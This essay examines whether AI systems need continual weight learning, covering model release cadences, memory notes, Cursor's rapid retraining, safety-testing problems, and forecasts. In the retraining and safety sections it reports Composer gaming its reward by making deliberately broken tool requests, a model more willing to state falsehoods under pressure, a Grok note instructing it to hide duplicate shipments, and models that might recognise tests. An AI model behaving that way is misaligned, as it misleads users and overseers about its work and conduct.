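One commenter suggested fine-tuning in layers to get around this. A legal AI company could train a model for law, then for one country's law, then for a particular firm and its departments. The commenter thought few companies do this now because general models improve so fast that it is hardly worth the effort. The post raises the related problem that a company with its own version of the weights may have to retrain it whenever a new base model comes out.

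### How often new models arrive, and how much they know

Anthropic's *Release notes* list five Opus models in 2026, each released 42 to 73 days after its predecessor, about 60 days on average. OpenAI's main models, from GPT-5.4 in March to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, came out 49 to 77 days apart, going by the dates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026), Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Google's gaps are harder to compare because it updates several lines of models at different times.

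The models' knowledge was two to five months old at release. Except for Opus 5's, the cutoff dates below come from the developers, in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and models overview, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports the cutoff for Opus 5, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the date for Gemini.

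| Model | Release in 2026 | Knowledge ends | Approximate age at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | August 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | January 2026 | 2½ months |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | January 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | May 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | June 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 30 April 2026 | 4 months |
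| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September (date of model card) | March 2026 | 5 months |

A new model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have the same cutoff, so Opus users had to wait until Opus 5 in late July for a model trained on anything from early February. A model's knowledge can also be older in some fields than in others. Google DeepMind warns that in some fields Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may largely stop at January 2025, about 19 months before the date of its model card. Models can search the web for recent public facts, so the delay probably matters more for skills that take practice, such as using a new programming library well.

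These intervals are close to the post's hypothetical 50 days. In 60 days, a model would write 600,000 tokens of memories at the faster rate, which is more than the space allows, and 60,000 at the slower rate, which is about an eighth of the space. So as long as most of the detail goes into documentation, new models arrive often enough that space isn't the main problem.

Developers already use parts of the plan. Since July 2026, Claude's memory has consisted of separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. But a successor may interpret the same note differently, which can cause trouble. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises customers to test their applications on a replacement before the old model is retired, and promises at least 60 days' notice.

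### Retraining within hours

According to Transformer, updating a model means retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. A reader objected in the comments that developers can continue training an existing model and mix in some older data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shown that updates can be much smaller and faster than a full retraining.

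Its first system of this kind was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

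0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects reactions and trains the next. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model, released in September 2025, made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw far fewer that they rejected, so the main improvement was in withholding bad suggestions.

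Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse.
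5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

In a comparison on live users, edits by Composer 1.5 after this training were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and delays by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how many rounds of training it took to produce them.

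Ordinary releases can produce similar gains. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate for a new code-suggestion model that the company developed with feedback from programmers. Cursor itself still relies on larger releases. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that model's substantial improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. Fast retraining seems to be a useful addition to the usual releases, but there is no sign yet that it could replace them.

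Composer also learned some things that Cursor didn't want. At first, the training discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a deliberately broken request when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A bad lesson like these spreads to every user at the next update, whereas a bad note usually affects only the people who share it.

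### What retraining leaves out

Cursor's models learn lastingly from the combined reactions of a very large number of users. A programmer who corrects Composer in the morning may get a new version by the evening, but it won't necessarily have learned that correction. *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that its plan would amount to continual learning if the time between releases shrank to an hour. Cursor's release schedule is close to that, but its training doesn't give each workplace a model that has learned that workplace's history.

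Private knowledge is the clearest gap in what retraining passes on to a new model. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback and bug reports, or data that users have explicitly allowed Anthropic to use. According to *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access*, the company keeps traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days but will not train new models on it. So most of what a model learns about a company's billing software will not be in its successor's weights.

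One commenter on the post suggested publishing documentation online so that future models would train on it. The commenter, who writes a lot online, expected Opus 4.6 to know some of their older essays but still had to supply a recent style manual as context. Publishing could work well for open-source software, but a law firm can't publish its clients' files.

Retraining can pass on tacit skill when many users need the same skill and their reactions show whether the model has it. Cursor's Tab model learned when not to offer a suggestion without anyone writing a rule for each case. But one workplace may not produce enough data. In the post's example, ten tasks a day at 500,000 tokens each produce 5 million tokens a day, so collecting a billion would take 200 days. Composer uses several billion tokens in each round of retraining because users' reactions are a noisy guide to quality. Cursor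 is exploring versions for particular organisations, which might suit a company with thousands of programmers better than an office of five.

Agents sometimes need to learn something before the next release. If a supplier changes its delivery day on Monday, an agent needs to know by Tuesday, and a note is enough. Fast retraining could help with urgent problems that affect many users, but only if users react quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. Feedback can also be slow because a mistake goes unnoticed, as when a badly worded contract causes no complaint for years.

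Together, notes and frequent releases can supply most new facts and many general skills, even if no copy of the model retains what it learns. They help least with skills that are specific to one workplace and hard to write down. Nobody has measured how much valuable work depends on such skills. The amount matters more for replacing experienced employees than for research on public problems, where a developer can train the next model on the published results.

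### What a safety test still covers

Fixed weights also make a model easier to test. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains, evaluators can examine the same model that the public will use, and their results stay valid until the next update. If the weights change during use, the results gradually become outdated.

Even ordinary releases can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour in Sonnet 5.5, which did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of them. But on a separate test, it was more likely than Sonnet 5 to say something it believed was false when pressured. Evaluators would have missed this if they had assumed the new model was at least as honest as the old one in every respect.

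Axios reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that its hacking ability might reach the company's "critical" level. Retraining every five hours leaves no time for such a delay, and could produce as many as 288 versions in the 60 days between two typical Opus releases. Cursor tests each version of Composer before release, but Jackson and colleagues describe checks for declining performance and don't mention tests for dangerous abilities.

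The Oxford initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Users occasionally object when it refuses a request, for instance by saying that they are security professionals who need the help for their work. Some of them have legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations the assistant learns to refuse less because that satisfies users, without anyone attacking it. There is no evidence that Composer has changed in this way, but Cursor does treat dissatisfied messages as a sign of failure, and users are likely to send them after a refusal. Catastrophic forgetting could cause similar damage, because new training changes the same weights that hold a model's safety training.

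The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. The Oxford initiative suggests several responses, including automatic retesting when a model has changed too much, detailed logs of what it learned, and separate parts for safety and for new learning, but says none of these is fully developed. Constant testing could also give misleading results, because a model that learns from use could learn to recognise tests and behave better during them.

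A developer can undo a bad update by restoring the previous version. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI intended the update to improve the length of the model's answers, but automatic monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. Restoring the old weights also removes anything useful the model learned in the update.

Notes can also make a safety test less informative, even though the weights stay the same. On a test of political even-handedness, Sonnet 5.5's score for acknowledging other viewpoints was 41.4 percent without added instructions and 60.2 percent with the standing instructions Anthropic uses on its website. A file of notes can likewise improve or worsen a model's behavior. Grok 4.7 kept a note with an instruction to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, and a test with an empty notes file would not have covered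 what the model did after reading it.

But people can find such a note, read it and delete it, which they can't do with a pattern in the weights. Users of Claude can edit or delete individual memories. This advantage depends on notes staying readable, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that its training method might push models towards dense notes that people struggle to understand. Outside evaluators can't inspect the private notes of millions of users. They could test each release with a range of sample notes, including false and harmful ones, and the results would stay useful until the developer changed the weights.

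## What forecasters conclude, and what the amnesia cases add

Almost every forecaster thinks lasting learning would make AI more valuable. They disagree about how soon someone will build it and how much AI could change the world before then. Dwarkesh Patel has argued most persistently that AI without it could change rather little.

### Patel: employees improve and models don't

In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get better with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work at about 5 out of 10 and still paid people to do these jobs. A model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement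 was gone by the next session.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student home after a mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play, and better notes won't solve the problem.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that companies could still collect enough data to automate such work within five years. Patel gave even odds that an AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. He expected very fast change after that, because copies of a model could pool what they learned in every job.

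According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel about the problem. In a passage the Dwarkesh Podcast published in December 2025, Patel predicted that in 2026 a lab would release something it called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He pointed out that in-context learning had developed in the same way and was still improving years after GPT-3.

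His forecast dates have changed more than his argument. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he still doubts that AI can do whole jobs as well as people if all it can carry from one session to the next is text files it has written. In November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his view that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and repeated that the missing learning abilities make today's models less productive. So even the best-known advocate of lasting learning doesn't take its absence as a reason to expect slow progress this decade.

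The saxophone example is persuasive about basic skills, but a model is not a beginner at most office work. It is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and reads the previous player's notes. She would play well on the first night but still get some things wrong, such as how long the singer likes to hold a pause. The example leaves open the main question, which is how much of a job depends on such details.

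Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that his median estimate for dramatic change was also about 2032, but he disagreed about the obstacle. He argued that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving on both counts. He thought some simple fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as being confused.

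Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people. He estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that a large training run in the near future would use 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as many. A model that learned as much from each operation as a person does would therefore probably soon far surpass any person.

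*AI 2027* is an imagined history of the next few years of AI. One of its authors replied to Patel that they seriously disagreed only about learning on the job. He gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. An idea that would otherwise have taken until 2032 might arrive within months. In his scenario, a developer starts with a crude method, adding another round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day. Mowshowitz was also less sceptical than Patel, and gave his reasons point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

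### Amodei: what models already have may be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite side in a 2026 interview, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei*. He places a model's training somewhere between human evolution and a person's long-term learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and the context window lets it pick up what is particular to the job. He said the two "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He was more confident that they would take AI most of the way there and bring in trillions of dollars.

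Amodei also thought there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two. But his answer to Patel's example of a video editor didn't depend on it. He said the AI would look through past interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and ask the staff questions. Patel asked when he would have no preference between such an AI and a human editor after six months with each. Amodei's hunch, at about even odds, was that this would happen in one to three years, and he was at least 95 percent sure it would happen within ten.

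Amodei's main evidence came from programming. Some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write code themselves, and he said that unfamiliarity with the company's code was not among the main complaints about Claude. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory. Amodei replied that this supports his view, since a new employee might need six months to understand code that a model can take in by reading.

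Both points seem right, and together they narrow the disagreement. Where the record contains what a newcomer needs to know, reading can replace months on the job. Software projects record more of this than most work does, though the agents that wrote the C compiler still missed some of it. Patel also mentioned a study in which experienced developers, working on projects they knew well, felt faster with AI help but got about 20 percent less done. The models in that study are now old, but the result is a good reason to distrust impressions of productivity, including those of people who sell the models.

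Amodei and Patel also disagreed about longer context windows. Amodei guessed that a million words would take a person days or weeks to read. If a million tokens is worth one or two weeks of experience, six months would need about 13 to 26 million, which is within the 10 to 100 million that Patel suggested. Patel objected that windows had hardly grown in two years and that models got worse as they filled. Amodei called this an engineering problem, in which developers have to train models on long texts and find room in the chips' memory to serve them. Solving it could be expensive, since 20 times as much text takes about 400 times as many comparisons between tokens.

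*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes a position similar to Amodei's, with more emphasis on notes. Its author is fairly confident that context and memory files can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

### Byrnes: copying a learner is not learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like learning bears on AI safety, thinks something more basic is missing. Suppose a developer trains a language model to predict a second system's moves as that system learns a video game over a million rounds, then freezes the model. The frozen model may copy how the second system plays at any stage it has seen. But to copy how the second system would keep improving, the model would have to reproduce a huge number of weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a system becomes after a million updates is to carry them out.

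He proposes training a model on text that never mentions linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking it to solve problems that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail because each idea in the books builds on others, and all of them would be unfamiliar to a model with fixed weights every time it produced a token. A student learns as she reads the same books, so the word "matrix" is familiar to her by chapter ten.

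A good reply to this is that a model doesn't have to understand everything at once, because it can write down an explanation that suits it, read it at the next step and build on it. Byrnes answers that a model's own explanation is just more textbook material. Whether he is right depends on how much a well-chosen explanation can help a model whose weights don't change, and nobody has tested this.

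The most relevant evidence is mixed. On CL-bench, even the best model solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks that depended on unfamiliar material, though the scoring was very strict. The proofs of autumn 2026 make it hard to believe that AI can only rearrange familiar ideas. But they don't refute Byrnes, because the developers haven't disclosed whether any weights changed while the AI was working on the proofs.

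His argument is also narrower than people often take it to be. It concerns models that learn by imitation, and he says it doesn't rule out language models becoming superintelligent. In a long discussion of it among readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader quoted Byrnes's further belief that nobody could turn the later stages of a language model's training into a real continual learner. The reader didn't know Byrnes's reason but suspected the obstacle was economic, since a company would have to retrain its own version whenever a new base model came out.

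Another reader had found Byrnes convincing but was swayed by the idea that labs are content to scale up what works. If scaling stopped working, they could all start looking for a new method at once. This is a reason to expect somebody to solve the problem eventually, but not by any particular year.

### The case for lasting learning soon

A language model already has two very large memories, its weights and its context window. If all that is missing is a way to store information from the context window in the weights, a model that gained it could improve suddenly. Forecasters sometimes call this kind of unused advantage an overhang.

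Google's Nested Learning experiments give some support to this idea. In one, a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material it was given. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost most of its ability in Manchu when it moved on to Kalamang. With three added levels of memory that updated at different speeds, it did almost as well as if it had learned each language alone. However, the models were small, and learning to translate two languages involves much less than learning an office job over six months.

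Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed are more confident. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they consider catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and think language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. They argue that the world is too complicated for any agent or simulator to capture in advance, so an agent has to keep updating. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, so they have an interest in these claims.

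Much depends on what counts as solving lasting learning. Cursor already retrains a model on its users' reactions every few hours, which is a kind of lasting learning, but it doesn't teach the model one customer's habits. The speed of learning also matters. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that an assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person learns from 5 to 10, and nobody would put up with that.

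Cost could also limit who benefits from lasting learning. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 makes full use of its chips only when more than 2,400 conversations share the same weights. A large company might have that much traffic, but an individual with personal weights might pay over 100 times as much for the same work. Lasting learning could therefore become practical for large companies years before it is useful to individuals.

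### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now has some of the shortest published timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

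Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's main model doesn't appear to treat lasting learning as a separate step. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding: METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which they favour. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extend the trend to the level they expect from a fully automated coder.

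Amodei's figures illustrate such a trend, although they describe the speed-up of the company's work as a whole. He put the speed-up at about 5 percent in mid-2025 and 15 to 20 percent six months later, which is one and a half to two doublings, or one every three to four months.

A trend like this already reflects whatever harm a lack of lasting learning does today. Forecasters who extend it are assuming that the harm won't grow as the remaining work gets harder, or that somebody will solve the problem in time. Either could be true, but if the last few tasks that need people depend on years of experience, uplift could rise quickly and then stall just short of full automation.

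Other forecasters look at the same evidence and give later dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. The two agreed that this difference was not huge, since either chance is high enough to need a plan.

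Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports his argument that a system trained entirely inside a data center could be too capable for people to compete with. If so, AI doesn't need experience in ordinary workplaces to be transformative. It doesn't follow that fixed weights are enough, because such a system could be updating its weights all the time.

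In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of past predictions, said 2047. The milestone doesn't specify how AI learns, so we can't tell from the dates how much weight the panel gave to lasting learning. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs.

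Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), offer no comparable date. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. On that view, even a model that learned on the job would transform the economy slowly. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work, where learning from experience would probably help most.

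### Where the disagreement sits

A short formula separates these positions. Let L mean that somebody has solved lasting learning by a certain date, and T that transformative AI exists by then. The probability of T is

P(T) = P(L) P(T|L) + (1 − P(L)) P(T|not L),

where P(T|L) is the chance of transformative AI if lasting learning has been solved, and P(T|not L) is the chance if it hasn't.

Take two people who both give L even odds and agree that P(T|L) is 0.6. One thinks notes and long context windows would do nearly as well, and sets P(T|not L) at 0.5. The other thinks lasting learning is close to essential, and sets it at 0.1. These numbers are only illustrations. The first person gets

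0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55,

and the second gets

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

The whole difference comes from P(T|not L). To say that lasting learning is on the critical path is to say that this number is close to zero. The number matters less the more likely L is:

| Chance that L is solved | Overall chance of T if notes nearly suffice (0.5) | Overall chance of T if L is nearly essential (0.1) |
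|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Two people can disagree completely about whether transformative work requires lasting learning and still make almost the same forecast, if both expect lasting learning soon. Sutton and Javed seem to give lasting learning a high probability, P(L), and transformative work without it a low one, P(T|not L). Amodei puts both probabilities fairly high. In June 2025, Patel put both fairly low for dates before 2032.

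There is a trap in the formula, because L and T can rise and fall together for other reasons. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, L has a 90 percent chance and T an 80 percent chance. If it is slow, each has a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that L has no effect on T at all. Then

P(T|L) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.73,

P(T|not L) = (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.17.

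A low P(T|not L) can make lasting learning look crucial even if it contributes nothing, because a world in which nobody has solved it by 2035 is probably one in which AI research went badly in general. For example, someone who expects AI with fixed weights to automate AI research and then invent lasting learning should give a low P(T|not L), while believing that today's lack of lasting learning delays nothing. The useful question is what systems could do if developers had everything else but were still stuck with fixed weights. Amnesia might tell us something about that version of P(T|not L).

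### Amnesia as evidence

Few people with severe amnesia hold skilled jobs, and none of the patients in the published cases made a great discovery after their injury. The lack of discoveries is almost no evidence that fixed-weight systems will achieve little, because hardly anyone makes a great discovery. Suppose one person in 100,000 does, and that researchers have closely studied 500 people with severe amnesia. Even if amnesia made no difference, the expected number of great discoveries among them would be 0.005.

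Amnesia patients' ordinary failures are a better guide to people than to AI. Patients' working memories are far smaller than a context window, and their injuries may have impaired more than memory. Judging fixed-weight systems by these failures therefore underestimates them.

Models have another advantage over amnesic patients because they can be copied. Copies can divide the work and check one another, as they did in the two-thirds campaign, while a patient has to do all the work and find every mistake alone. But copies can share blind spots, as Claude and its critic did in Pokémon.

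The patients' successes overstate how far an AI without lasting learning could go. H.D. and the woman in Phoenix relied on lasting learning, which a fixed-weight model can't do during use. Colleagues and relatives also helped several of the patients. AI systems get help too, from people such as Carlini, but an AI that needs help doesn't meet Karnofsky's first two conditions for transformative AI, which require it to work unaided.

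The amnesia cases are a limited test of Patel's argument because amnesia usually spares procedural memory. Patel's example is learning the saxophone, and playing an instrument relies heavily on that kind of memory. An amnesic person could probably learn some saxophone by practice, as Molaison learned mirror drawing, but Patel's line of beginners could not. Amnesia mostly removes memory of facts and events, which notes replace fairly well, and leaves much of the tacit skill that Patel thinks notes can't replace. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how far anyone could get without either kind of learning.

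Selection affects the successes too, so Angie's case shows that notes can work but not how often they do.

| Inference from the cases | Does it survive? | Effect on the chance of T without L |
|---|---|---|
| Most amnesic people can't do skilled work, so fixed-weight AI can't | No: small working memory and other brain damage explain too much | None |
| Amnesic people score low on invention, so fixed-weight AI will | No: the injury itself may impair the combining of ideas | None |
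| H.D. held a full-time job, so lasting learning is unnecessary | No: she had learned the job lastingly | None; it suggests that slow, narrow learning is already worth having |
| Expert knowledge stays usable when little new can be added | Yes, for tasks that fit in one sitting | Slightly up |
| Someone with almost no new declarative memory can do a skilled job with notes | Yes, with good insight, intact habits and helpful colleagues | Up |
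| Notes fail when the writer doesn't foresee what will matter | Yes; AI agents fail in the same way | Down, mostly for long work that is hard to check |

Most of what the amnesia cases add comes from the last two inferences, which point in opposite directions. The last one adds little new, since the agents that ran shops and played Pokémon showed the same weakness directly. In general, results from AI agents deserve more weight than the amnesia cases because they don't have to be corrected for human limits, such as a seven-digit memory span, or for brain damage, such as an injured thalamus.

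Bayes' rule gives a sense of how far the remaining evidence should move a forecast. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. A forecaster might start with a 30 percent chance that fixed-weight systems could do transformative work by some date. Angie's career is somewhat more likely if notes can replace a great deal of memory. But the ratio can't be large, because someone who doubts that notes could support a scientific revolution can easily accept that they helped an intelligent woman manage projects.

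A ratio of 1.2 seems about right for the clinical cases as a whole, though this is a judgement. It raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.51, and the probability from 30 to about 34 percent. With P(L) at 0.5 and P(T|L) at 0.6, the overall chance of transformative AI rises from 45 to 47 percent. Even a ratio of 2, which would greatly overstate the strength of this evidence, would raise it only to about 53 percent.
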